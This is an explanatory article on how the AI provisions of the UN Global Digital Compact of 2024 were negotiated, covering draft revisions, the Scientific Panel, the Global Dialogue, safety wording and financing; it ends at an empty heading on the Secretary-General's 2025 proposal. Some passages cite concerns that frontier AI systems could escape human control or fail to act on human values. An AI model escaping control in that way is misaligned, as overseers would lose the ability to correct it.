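# How AI was negotiated in the UN Global Digital Compact of 2024

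## How the Compact was negotiated and what it says about AI

The Global Digital Compact is an agreement on digital technology that UN member states adopted on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York. It has five objectives. The first four cover internet access and digital skills, the digital economy, safety and human rights online, and data. The fifth covers artificial intelligence (AI) and takes up fourteen paragraphs. There, states committed to setting up an international scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on governing it. They also asked the UN Secretary-General to propose ways to pay for AI skills and computing power in developing countries. Governments had argued for months over how much to say about AI safety, how much help poorer countries should get, and how far the UN's authority should reach.

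### Legal status and scope

The Compact is not legally binding. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future (the Pact), the summit's main outcome document, and the General Assembly adopted the two together as resolution 79/1. *Quarterly report 03/2024* (2024), by DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de internet domain, classes both as political recommendations without force in international law. The Assembly adopted them without a vote, as Davies (2024) reported for Euronews, after a late Russian amendment had failed. Adoption by consensus means only that no state forced a vote on the text at the final step, and some of the 193 governments may still have disagreed with parts of it.

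When states "commit" to something in the Compact, they make a political promise, and a government that ignores it faces criticism at most. Paragraph 64 also leaves states room in how they keep their promises, because it says they will carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities". In *A New Era In Digital Governance*, a New York University analysis, Wainaina and Marani (2024) trace such safeguards to governments that demanded them in return for their endorsement.

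In paragraph 4 of the adopted text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, states say that they will pursue their goals "in the non-military domain". The agreement therefore does not cover autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI. The text does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether the agreement covers, for example, the work of an intelligence agency.

### From a proposal in 2021 to adoption in 2024

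Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a digital compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. In October 2022 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators, the diplomats who draft the text and lead the talks among member states. The timeline on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page lists eight thematic sessions that they held between March and June 2023, including one on AI and other emerging technologies. In May 2023 Guterres published a policy brief whose proposals included a high-level advisory body for AI, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* overview. On 10 October 2023 the Assembly's President appointed Sweden and Zambia as co-facilitators for the negotiations, with Zambia replacing Rwanda.

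The two co-facilitators, ambassadors Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, published the first negotiating text, the zero draft, on 1 April 2024. States gave it a first reading on 2 and 3 May. The revised version, Rev.1, came with a letter of 15 May, according to IISD (2024), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Rev.2 followed on 26 June. In a letter that Lucien (2024) posted to a mailing list in early June, the co-facilitators still aimed for consensus before the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's July meeting on its development goals.

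They missed that date and put Rev.3, dated 11 July, under a silence procedure. Under this procedure, a draft circulated with a deadline counts as agreed unless a state objects in time, which diplomats call breaking the silence. The General Assembly first used it during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024), and the co-facilitators had not applied it to the earlier drafts. *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024), by ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, reports that the text went out on 12 July and that states had until 15:00 New York time on 16 July to object. An objection reopens only the passages it concerns. The procedure puts pressure on lukewarm governments, since doing nothing counts as assent and objectors have only days to act, but a single state with a firm objection can keep a passage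 open.

States broke the silence on Rev.3. After more talks, the co-facilitators put forward Rev.4, dated 27 August, with a deadline of 29 August for objections. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reported that Russia and members of the G77 (the group in which most developing countries negotiate together) broke the silence again, mainly over human rights and internet shutdowns. On 6 September the co-facilitators finished a last version, passed it to the President of the General Assembly and urged governments to join the consensus. In the email thread *Latest on GDC*, which begins with Alexander (2024), a US State Department official wrote that only two paragraphs differed from Rev.4, and another participant identified them as those on internet shutdowns and online abuse.

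The AI section had probably reached its final form by late August, and most of it was older. The AI paragraphs in the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) match the adopted ones nearly sentence for sentence, apart from some wording on the panel and the dialogue and a weaker paragraph on financing. The limit to the non-military domain also took its final form in Rev.3. The zero draft had applied this limit only to AI safety standards. According to a participant in a discussion that Alexander (2024) opened on an ICANN mailing list, Rev.2 added it to four passages on capacity-building, and Rev.3 moved it to the preamble, where it applies to the whole document.

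Outsiders could openly follow only the first half of the negotiations. The co-facilitators published the zero draft, Rev.1 and Rev.2, and the UN hosts Rev.2 on its website under the title *Global Digital Compact* (2024). From July only member states took part in the talks. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), civil society groups complained on 19 July that Rev.3, unlike earlier versions, was not public. Copies leaked anyway, and the Internet Society and ICANN both commented on the draft in detail. Rev.4 leaked faster. On 28 August, a day before the deadline, Alexander sent the mailing list a copy received from several people that morning. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), from DNSRF, a research group on the internet's naming system, notes that a consultation on 22 August was the first chance for non-governmental groups to comment since the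 talks had closed to them. They had to comment without an official text of the draft.

### What the fourteen AI paragraphs do

Much of the meaning of a UN text depends on its verbs. When states "recognize" or "consider" something, they record a shared view. When they say "we will" or "we commit", they make a promise. The Assembly uses "request" to give a task to a UN official, and "call on" or "encourage" to address people it cannot instruct. Judged by its verbs, the AI objective (paragraphs 50 to 63) consists mostly of shared views and open-ended promises.

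Paragraph 50 of the Compact calls for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to governing AI, with all countries fully and equally represented. In paragraph 51, states acknowledge efforts under way elsewhere to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy, and the urgent need to assess how AI systems will affect development and people's rights. The promises begin in paragraph 52, where states commit to fair ways of sharing AI's benefits and reducing its risks, in line with international law and taking into account the ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. In paragraph 53, they also promise to govern AI in the public interest, support local languages and data, and address harm to jobs and the environment. In paragraph 54, they recognise that the UN has "an important role" in AI governance.

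Paragraph 55 gathers four general aims. States will:

- assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it;
- help different countries' approaches to governing AI work together;
- build capacities, meaning the skills and other means that countries need to use, develop and govern AI;
- promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight".

None of the paragraphs so far names anyone who must act or sets a date for acting. Elsewhere in the Compact, states attached a 2030 deadline to long lists of commitments, such as connecting schools and hospitals, but the AI objective has no such deadline.

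Three paragraphs contain steps on AI that an observer could later verify. In paragraph 56, states commit to establish, within the UN, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They also commit to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) among governments and other interested parties, on the margins of existing UN meetings. Paragraph 56 would not have produced either body by itself, since it does not specify the panel's size, members, budget or reports. To set up both, paragraph 57 asks the President of the General Assembly to appoint two new co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, during the Assembly's 79th session (September 2024 to September 2025). The co-facilitators were to work out the terms for both bodies through another negotiation among states,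 for the Assembly to adopt.

In paragraph 63, member states ask the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building and to submit them in the same session. Like paragraph 57, this paragraph specifies an official, a task and a date. But it guarantees only a set of options for the Assembly to consider, while the procedure in paragraph 57 leads to a decision that creates institutions.

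The paragraphs in between are again general and require no separate reporting. States call on standards organisations to develop compatible AI standards (58), promise to promote AI systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity (59), and encourage partnerships for training and for access to open models, data and computing power (60). They will use existing UN channels to build AI capacity (61) and promote cooperation between richer and poorer countries and among developing countries (62).

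The adopted Compact does not specify how often the Global Dialogue should meet, though the zero draft had proposed an annual meeting. Some accounts say it meets twice a year, and DENIC lists this among the Compact's AI provisions, but that schedule comes from a different document, which a group of experts published three days before the summit.

### The Advisory Body and its seven recommendations

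Guterres set up that group, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), in October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. They issued an interim report in December 2023 and a final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024.

The report's best-known finding is a count of the countries that take part in international AI governance. The Advisory Body examined seven initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a Global Partnership on AI declaration, a G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 to none. Those 118 include 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific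 group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

The seven countries with a full score are the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. No other country could have a full score because the sample includes a G7 statement, so the figure of seven is less informative than it seems. The figure of 118 is more informative because it shows how many governments had no part in the best-known agreements outside the UN, which is the gap the Advisory Body wanted the UN to fill. However, it also depends on the sample, which excludes regional initiatives, UNESCO's recommendation and the two resolutions on AI that the General Assembly passed in 2024.

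The final report's seven recommendations overlap heavily with the Compact. They overlap almost as heavily with the zero draft, which came out more than five months before the report. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* page reproduces that draft in full.

| Advisory Body, September 2024 | Zero draft, April 2024 | Adopted Compact |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Panel with six-monthly reports | Scientific Panel, details left to a later negotiation |
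| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Annual dialogue | Global Dialogue, no frequency |
| AI standards exchange | Call on standards bodies to collaborate | Similar call, no exchange |
| Capacity development network | Partnerships and existing programmes | Partnerships and existing programmes, no network |
| Global fund for AI | Fund with a target of $100 million | Request for voluntary financing options |
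| Global AI data framework | General data standards, nothing specific to AI | Working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Office for digital and emerging technology | Request for a proposal for an office on digital cooperation |

DENIC counts the panel, the dialogue and the office as recommendations that the Compact had already implemented. It would be more accurate to say that the Compact had accepted the panel and the dialogue in principle, since both still needed terms of reference. States had asked only for a proposal for the office, with a remit wider than AI.

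The dates also make it hard to read the Compact as a response to the final report. In April, *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, agreed that the UN could usefully perform some functions in governing AI but warned the drafters not to pre-empt the Advisory Body, which was still consulting. The two efforts were nevertheless closely connected. The interim report was out before the zero draft, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gil, was a member of the Advisory Body while his office was running consultations on the Compact. Of the AI paragraphs, only paragraph 63, on financing, names the Advisory Body, referring to its recommendations on a global fund. Rev.3 had no such reference. If the AI section did not change after Rev.4, states were citing those recommendations about three weeks before the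 final report appeared.

### The review in 2027

States will review the Compact at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's 82nd session. The timeline on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* campaign page places the meeting in the third quarter of 2027. The Secretary-General is to prepare a progress report for it. During the 81st session, which opened in September 2026, the Assembly's President is to appoint co-facilitators to settle how the meeting will work and how companies, researchers and civil society can contribute. The zero draft proposed a review every two years, each with a negotiated declaration, and annual reports in between. The adopted text provides for one meeting on all five objectives and sets no separate test for AI. Some negotiators later tried to give AI more weight at that meeting. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel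 on AI* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft under which the review's co-facilitators would have led talks on a declaration on AI governance, as an input to the 2027 meeting.

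## AI safety provisions from the first draft to the final text

While UN member states were negotiating the Compact, a smaller group of governments was cooperating on AI safety outside the UN. The zero draft would have connected the two efforts. Officials from new government AI safety institutes would have joined the UN's AI dialogue, a scientific panel would have issued early warnings, and states would have supported common safety standards. Most of these provisions were gone from the text by July 2024. A year later the General Assembly restored a reporting duty for the Scientific Panel, but it was weaker than the one in the zero draft.

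### The safety summits and institutes

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI, the UN, and Global AI Governance*, 28 countries and the European Union committed there to cooperate on AI safety. The summit focused on frontier safety, or work on severe risks from the most capable AI models, such as large-scale misuse or loss of human control. The participants also commissioned a scientific report on these risks, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair.

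*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes how Bengio's team worked. Experts from thirty countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record their dissent, but the chair had full editorial control. The team relied on published sources and could not use confidential company data. It presented an interim version of its report at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the same month that Rev.1 of the Compact came out.

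AI safety institutes are government bodies that study advanced AI models and promote safe practices. According to Pouget and colleagues, ten countries and the EU had committed to founding one by August 2024 and were planning an international network. Most UN members had no institute and no prospect of one soon. China, a leading developer of AI, had not formed one either.

### How the three provisions changed

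The table follows three provisions from the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* (2024) to the adopted text.

| Text | Scientific Panel | Dialogue | Safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Reports every six months; early warning "as necessary" | Annual meeting of experts, including AI safety institutes; promotes standards from the safety summits | Support for harmonised norms, safety standards and risk management |
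| Rev.1, 15 May | Reports at no fixed interval; contributes to "mitigation measures" | Annual contact group of government experts responsible for AI safety and governance | Support for interoperable norms, safety standards and risk management |
| Rev.2, 26 June | Annual reports; helps identify knowledge gaps and emerging challenges | Annual dialogue among member states, informed by the Panel's reports | As in Rev.1 |
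| Rev.3, 11 July | Assessments, with no duty to report | Dialogue among governments and others, at no fixed interval; "could be informed" by the Panel's work | Sharing best practices and promoting common understanding |
| Adopted text, 22 September | As in Rev.3 | As in Rev.3, but with no mention of the Panel's work | As in Rev.3 |

*Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), a blog analysis from that summer, identifies the AI section as the part of the Compact that changed most between Rev.2 and Rev.3, two drafts fifteen days apart. The United States resisted a central UN role in AI, but it is unclear which governments asked for these deletions.

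Under the zero draft, the Scientific Panel would have published reports every six months and issued early warnings. The warnings would have alerted governments to a new danger, such as a model with an unexpected ability to assist cyberattacks, before the next report was due. Rev.1, dated 15 May, dropped both tasks and instead had the Panel contribute to "mitigation measures", which would have given it a role in reducing risks as well as identifying them. Rev.2 removed that role and restored regular reports, now once a year.

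Rev.3 removed the Panel's duty to publish. It also removed horizon-scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new developments, which all three earlier drafts had listed as a source for the Panel's reports. Under the adopted wording, which ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces, the Panel is to "promote scientific understanding" through assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, but need not publish anything.

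At least one group of specialists seems to have missed the change. On 27 August, more than six weeks after the date of Rev.3, Pouget and colleagues still said the proposed Panel would produce annual assessments, as in Rev.2.

The deletion probably did less damage than it might seem. States had already agreed to negotiate the Panel's terms of reference separately, so they were only postponing the decision on reports. But governments that wanted frequent reports had to argue for them again in 2025, with no agreed wording to cite.

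In the zero draft, the Global Dialogue was a meeting of experts. Staff of the safety institutes "or other equivalent offices" would have attended along with researchers, companies and civil society groups. Their tasks included promoting standards on non-military AI safety from the safety summits. Rev.1 replaced this meeting with an International Contact Group on AI Governance, whose members would have exchanged good practices on AI safety once a year. Rev.2 replaced the contact group with a dialogue among member states on AI governance in general. From then on, the text mentioned neither the officials responsible for safety nor the summits.

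This removed a regular meeting between people who evaluate advanced models and officials from countries that cannot evaluate them. But there was a reasonable case for the change. Most governments had played no part in the summits, so the zero draft would have had the UN promote standards written by a minority of its members. The draft would also have favoured the few countries with a safety institute, even though other offices could attend the meeting.

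The link between the Global Dialogue and the Panel weakened in two steps. In Rev.2, the Panel's reports "would" inform the dialogue. In Rev.3, the United Nations draft put under the silence procedure, "would" became "could". The adopted text contains no link, so governments could hold a Global Dialogue without looking at the Panel's findings.

The zero draft, Rev.1 and Rev.2 all supported common safety standards and risk management. Rev.3 replaced both with sharing best practices and promoting common understanding. A standard sets a requirement that an auditor can check a product or company against, while a best practice is an example that others may follow or ignore. Rev.2 had already dropped Rev.1's encouragement of partnerships to promote guidance on AI risk management for the public sector. The corresponding paragraph of Rev.2 covers only training, access to resources and help for small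 companies.

Paragraph 58 of the Compact still asks standards organisations to develop AI standards that "uphold safety". These are mostly technical bodies whose standards companies adopt voluntarily, but governments no longer promise to support common safety standards themselves.

### What the adopted text contains and omits

Four passages on risk and safety remained in the adopted text. In paragraph 3, states recognise new risks for humanity, "some of which are not yet fully known", and the need to identify and mitigate them. In the other three, they promise "robust human oversight" (55d), give the Panel the task of assessing risks (56a) and call for safety in AI standards (58).

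The co-facilitators added a commitment to human oversight to the AI objective in Rev.2, which no longer included the contact group of safety officials. The objective had no such commitment in the zero draft or Rev.1, although Rev.1 listed effective human oversight among its general principles. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* describes Rev.2 as lighter in some places and stronger in others. The commitment covers any AI system, from a program that sorts welfare claims to the most capable general model, and the text does not specify what oversight requires.

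The adopted Compact does not mention frontier models, loss of control or catastrophic risks from AI. It has no provision for testing models before release or for reporting AI incidents. It also sets no capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer would have to add safeguards or stop. Its closest provision to a technical safety measure is in the part on information integrity, outside the AI objective, where states call on companies to build safeguards into the training of AI models. That passage is about harmful AI-generated content, such as hate speech.

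The AI section of the zero draft did not include any of these items either, so the omission dates back to the first draft, and perhaps to the consultations before it. The draft had no specific rules on frontier safety for negotiators to remove, although they did remove links to the institutions that worked on it.

### Arguments over the omissions

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance had asked for such rules during the consultations. Its early 2023 submission, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, urged states to concentrate on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. It argued that these models gain new abilities as developers add computing power, that nobody can predict which ones, and that developers cannot reliably make the models act in line with human values. The institute proposed an international forum for AI auditors,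 like one that nuclear regulators have at the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also asked for common standards for reporting incidents, whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced AI, and compatible safety standards. Of these four proposals, only the safety standards have a counterpart in the Compact's AI objective, in paragraph 58.

*Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (SebastianSchmidt, 2024) summarizes the institute's response to the zero draft, which praised the draft's precise commitments and new mechanisms but also identified several gaps. The draft did not distinguish narrow AI, which performs a limited task such as translation, from advanced AI. It set no "red lines", meaning thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable. It also left open where and how governments would make decisions on AI.

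The adopted Compact still uses one term for all AI, whether narrow or advanced. The distinction matters because much of the Compact is about access. If a text treats AI as a single technology, a strict safety rule can look like a restriction on the tools that developing countries want for farming or health care. With separate categories, states could regulate a few powerful models strictly and share the rest freely.

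Thorsten Jelinek, a digital governance expert at the Hertie School in Berlin, made a different criticism in The Irish Times' *A global pact to keep AI in check* (2024). He called it "utopian" to expect risk-based regulation, the approach paragraph 50 endorses, to protect people from ubiquitous, highly capable AI. Such regulation usually imposes stricter rules on more dangerous uses, which is difficult when the same model can write a school lesson and help plan a cyberattack.

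Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes a much more demanding proposal. Frontier developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. An international body could later set standards for checking how countries enforce this, and states could make market access depend on compliance. The Compact has nothing comparable. It could not have imposed such duties because it is non-binding, but it could have started a negotiation about them, as it did for the Panel and the Dialogue.

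Pouget and colleagues make the best case for keeping technical safety work outside the UN. Their paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They argue that no single institution can produce an assessment that is fast, technically deep, independent and acceptable to every government. A report only on advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the benefits, including China and France as well as poorer states. A broader report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about. Companies also often hold the up-to-date information on frontier models, and they may prefer not to share it with a large political body.

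They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would cover AI's risks and benefits broadly, in a slow process that involved governments closely to build political acceptance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a similar process, in which government representatives approve the summary for policymakers line by line and the whole process takes five to seven years. Independent scientists at another organisation would assess the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, to keep up with the technology.

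This is a good argument against making one UN panel do everything, and it makes the loss of the six-monthly reports easier to defend. It does less to justify the Compact's omission of severe risks, because states could have recognised loss of control as a shared concern without confidential data or technical staff. The plan also depends on a reliable host for the second report, and Pouget and colleagues found no ideal candidate. The network of safety institutes included too few countries, the OECD would have trouble including China as an equal partner, and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, lacked stable funding. If only one report were possible, Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led one would probably be the most viable.

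### The reporting duties that returned in 2025

The General Assembly set the terms for both bodies in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel must synthesise existing research and issue one annual summary report, including thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a policy's likely effects but should not tell governments to adopt it.

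According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the Panel has 40 members and presents its report to the Global Dialogue. It also gives updates on its work and hears views up to twice a year. The resolution thus brought back the annual report of Rev.2 and tied the Panel more closely to the Dialogue than any published draft of the Compact had. The updates may resemble the six-monthly schedule in the zero draft, but "up to twice" is a maximum, and an update on the Panel's work need not contain new findings.

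The early-warning task was not restored. The Panel could perhaps use a thematic brief for a similar purpose, but it is not required to warn governments about new dangers it identifies. The "mitigation measures" of Rev.1 were only partly restored, because a non-prescriptive report can compare possible remedies but not recommend one.

Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had tried to influence these terms with *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which supported a "comprehensive, objective, and timely assessment" and suggested that the Panel decide by supermajority vote. The paper acknowledged that this might differ from the practice of bodies like the IPCC, but pointed out that the General Assembly requires a two-thirds majority for its most important decisions. Such a rule would matter most for severe risks from advanced AI, on which experts disagree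 sharply, because a small minority could not keep a finding out of the report.

The resulting Panel is a body of individual experts. It resembles the UN's scientific committee on radiation, where governments comment on the work but do not approve it, more than the IPCC, which Pouget and colleagues had recommended as a model. They had expected the radiation committee's arrangement to work less well for AI, since radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

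### The Panel's first report and the Geneva Dialogue

The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, shortly before the first Global Dialogue. The Panel's main concern is the concentration of AI in two countries (The Next Web, 2026). The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, and companies from these two countries build most frontier models. The Panel also warned that the chance to establish effective global oversight may not last.

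On this account, the report treats frontier AI more as a problem of unequal power than as a source of catastrophic accidents or misuse. It comes closest to frontier safety in discussing what it calls the "evidence dilemma". Bengio's team had used the same term in 2025 to describe how governments may act too late if they wait for firm evidence of a risk, but may choose measures that prove useless if they act early. The early-warning function in the zero draft would have been one way to ease this problem. Criticism of the Panel's report has also focused on AI concentration. Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it* objects that a proposed UN fund could leave countries dependent on the same large technology companies.

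Frontier safety remained the main subject of the separate report that began at Bletchley. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a February 2026 session at which Bengio named the rapid rise of AI agents that can work on their own for extended periods as a notable change since the report's previous edition. The world now broadly has the two reports that Pouget and colleagues wanted, although the UN's is annual and comes from experts, whereas they had envisaged a slower one that governments would help to write.

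The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN convened all 193 member states, and the Panel's first report informed their discussions. The Panel and the Dialogue were therefore linked in practice, although negotiators had deleted that link from the Compact. Within the same six weeks or so, executives of frontier AI companies had joined G7 leaders at their summit in Évian, France, so the smaller and richer group still had direct access to the developers.

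Some experts wanted the Dialogue to address frontier safety. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed that governments negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap, whose first pillar would include a common framework for evaluating frontier models. In July, ICT4Peace (2026) called for binding rules on a short list of extreme risks: frontier systems that escape human control, and people who use advanced AI to cause biological, military or cyber harm. The rules would apply only above a threshold of computing power and capability, and voluntary cooperation would cover the rest. ICT4Peace compares this with banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, when countries agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banking rules to national governments.

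The proposal would give states thresholds and an explicit treatment of loss of control, both of which the Compact lacks. Its military part would need a different basis, since the Compact covers only the non-military domain. If the Panel's figures are right, binding rules of this kind would apply mainly to companies in the United States and China, and could hardly work unless both governments agreed to them.

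## Developing countries' demands for AI capacity and funding

Most developing countries worried about being left without AI, whereas the governments at Bletchley had worried about it becoming too capable. Developing countries wanted skills, data and computing power, and they wanted richer countries to help pay. The zero draft included a $100 million Global Fund, but the adopted text only requested voluntary financing options. In 2025 Guterres responded with a plan for a fund of at least $1 billion, but a year later he was still preparing recommendations for it.

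### What the G77 and China asked for

Cuba spoke for the G77 and China at the thematic session on AI in May 2023. In the *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023), it argued that any discussion of AI had to consider the digital divide, and that developing countries would need fast, reliable internet connections to benefit from a growing AI market. It also wanted the Compact to consider an international technology framework that would give developing countries "preferential access" to advanced technologies and end "discriminatory restrictions".

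By 2024 Uganda was speaking for the group. On 12 February, in the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), it asked that all countries participate fully and equally in decisions on governing AI, with the UN in a leading role. It also called for technology transfer "on favorable terms", meaning that owners of a technology share equipment and know-how more cheaply or freely than they would on the market. The group complained that the co-facilitators' issues paper, which summarised the 2023 discussions, left out technology transfer even though the group had raised it repeatedly.

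The G77 asked for measurable commitments in a second statement on 29 February. It also wanted the Compact's follow-up to monitor whether developing countries were receiving training, technology and finance, which would have made it easier to identify donors that broke their promises.

Rev.1 still included the fund. On 16 May the G77 praised the co-facilitators for cutting a text of more than 70 pages to 13 and for including several of the group's key points, although it wanted to study the draft more closely.

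Bangladesh's Permanent Mission to the UN called affordable connectivity a "fundamental prerequisite" for taking part in the digital economy and drew attention to the least developed countries. It also asked the Compact to recognise digital sovereignty, each country's right to regulate its digital environment according to its own values and priorities.

Others put more weight on rights and safety. According to an automatically generated summary of the United Nations consultation on 29 February, Colombia defended a model of internet governance in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments, and pointed out that developing countries supply vast amounts of data but lack the infrastructure to store and profit from it. Costa Rica wanted the Compact to separate safe from unsafe AI. China focused on technology transfer, infrastructure, finance and training.

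China's interests also differed from those of most of the group because it builds advanced AI itself. It considers itself a developing country, so a demand that developed countries share their technology does not oblige China to share its own.

Developing countries did best on participation, which was also the easiest of their demands for richer countries to accept. Paragraph 50 calls for full and equal representation, and every UN member can attend the Global Dialogue. None of the Compact's paragraphs on AI capacity-building promises technology transfer on favourable terms.

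### The American and Chinese resolutions

During the negotiations, the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI that appealed to developing countries. The Assembly adopted the US-led resolution, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. UN News (2024) reported that states recognised in it the particular challenges developing countries face in keeping up with AI, and urged one another to support them. They also called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI that respects human rights. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said her government intended the resolution to complement the Compact negotiations, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024).

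The G77 had been wary of the overlap between the Compact and other UN discussions on AI. The co-facilitators' outline of the Compact contained only a placeholder for AI, pending those discussions. In its statement of 29 February, the G77 insisted that talks on a General Assembly resolution should not pre-empt the Compact.

The Chinese-led resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July and dealt specifically with capacity-building. The draft in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) lists 28 sponsors, including Uganda, which was speaking for the G77, and Zambia, which was co-facilitating the Compact. In the resolution, states encourage more financing and technical assistance for developing countries and call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. That phrase could cover export controls on advanced chips, although the resolution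 does not mention them.

Resolution 78/311 was closer to the G77's agenda, but it did not meet the group's main demands either. It supports technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so a company can refuse or charge its usual price. It encourages financing but sets no amount and creates no fund. States asked the Secretary-General to report on the challenges developing countries face, but "within existing resources", which meant no extra money for the report.

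### How the Global Fund disappeared from the text

The zero draft of April 2024 proposed a fund that would launch in 2025 with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions. It would pay for data sets, computing power, training and AI applications. Rev.1 kept both the fund and the target, while Rev.2 kept the fund but dropped the amount.

Rev.3, issued on 11 July, dropped the fund and mentioned only "innovative financing options". The same draft weakened much of the safety wording. Ten days earlier, the Assembly had adopted resolution 78/311, which encouraged financing without setting a sum. Developing countries had backed that resolution, which may have made it harder for them to insist on a fund in the Compact. It is unclear which governments asked for the fund to be removed.

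The final wording, in paragraph 63, adds two requirements. The options must be "voluntary", which protects donors, and they must take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund, which kept the idea under consideration for developing countries. This looks like a compromise between the two sides.

No version of the compact would have required governments to pay, since even the zero draft's fund relied on voluntary contributions. But a fund with a target would have given donors an account to pay into and everyone else a figure to measure their contributions against. A request for options requires only a report, which the Assembly need not act on.

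The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks the Compact, lists a single milestone for paragraph 63, the submission of the Secretary-General's report, and marks it as completed. By this measure, states have carried out their commitment on AI financing before anyone has contributed any money. The paragraph requires the Secretary-General to consult "potential contributors" and the UN system, but does not mention the countries that would receive the money.

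The other capacity-building provisions, paragraphs 55(c) and 60 to 62 of the adopted text, create no duty to pay either. None specifies who must pay, how much or by when. A rich country could meet them by citing a training course it already funds, and it would be hard to prove that a country giving nothing had broken its commitment.

Even a firmer duty would not have guaranteed the money. UN members must pay towards the organisation's regular budget, yet 51 did not pay in full in 2023 and 140 paid late, according to figures Australia gave on behalf of itself, Canada and New Zealand, quoted in Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024).

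### The argument over public and private money

The donors' recorded objections to the fund were mostly practical. Global Policy Forum reported that when the co-facilitators presented the zero draft in April 2024, some governments from the global North wanted to avoid duplication and preferred to strengthen existing mechanisms. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* describes interest in the fund but also requests for details of what it would add and what it would cost. Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, wanted the drafters to be more ambitious.

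The Advisory Body later responded to the concern about duplication by finding that no existing global fund had the scale and mandate to pay for basic AI capacity. Existing UN funds had trouble raising private money, had little expertise in AI and did not always pay national governments directly. These are good reasons for a new fund, although donors could have tried to fix the existing ones instead.

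Critics outside government objected to the reliance on private money. A Bot Populi article written while Rev.4 was under negotiation called for international public financing of digital infrastructure in developing countries. It proposed raising the money through development aid, a tax on financial transactions, or a "Digital Development Tax" on large platform companies, an idea it attributed to Guterres.

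Bot Populi's main evidence came from mobile internet. By 2023, only 5 percent of the world's people lived out of reach of a mobile broadband network, but another 38 percent lived within reach of one and did not use it, often because they could not afford to. Bot Populi also reported that Meta's announcement of a translation model covering 54 African languages drove investors away from local businesses, even though local organisations' tools worked better in several of those languages.

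The mobile figures support only part of the argument. They show that networks can reach nearly everyone and still leave many people offline, but public money for networks or computing centres would not solve this unless it also made services cheaper. The translation example is more relevant to AI because it suggests that private investment can weaken the local capacity the Compact is supposed to build.

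The word "voluntary" in paragraph 63 largely settled this argument, because it meant that Guterres could not propose a compulsory tax under the Compact, including the one that Bot Populi attributed to him.

### The Secretary-General's proposal of 2025

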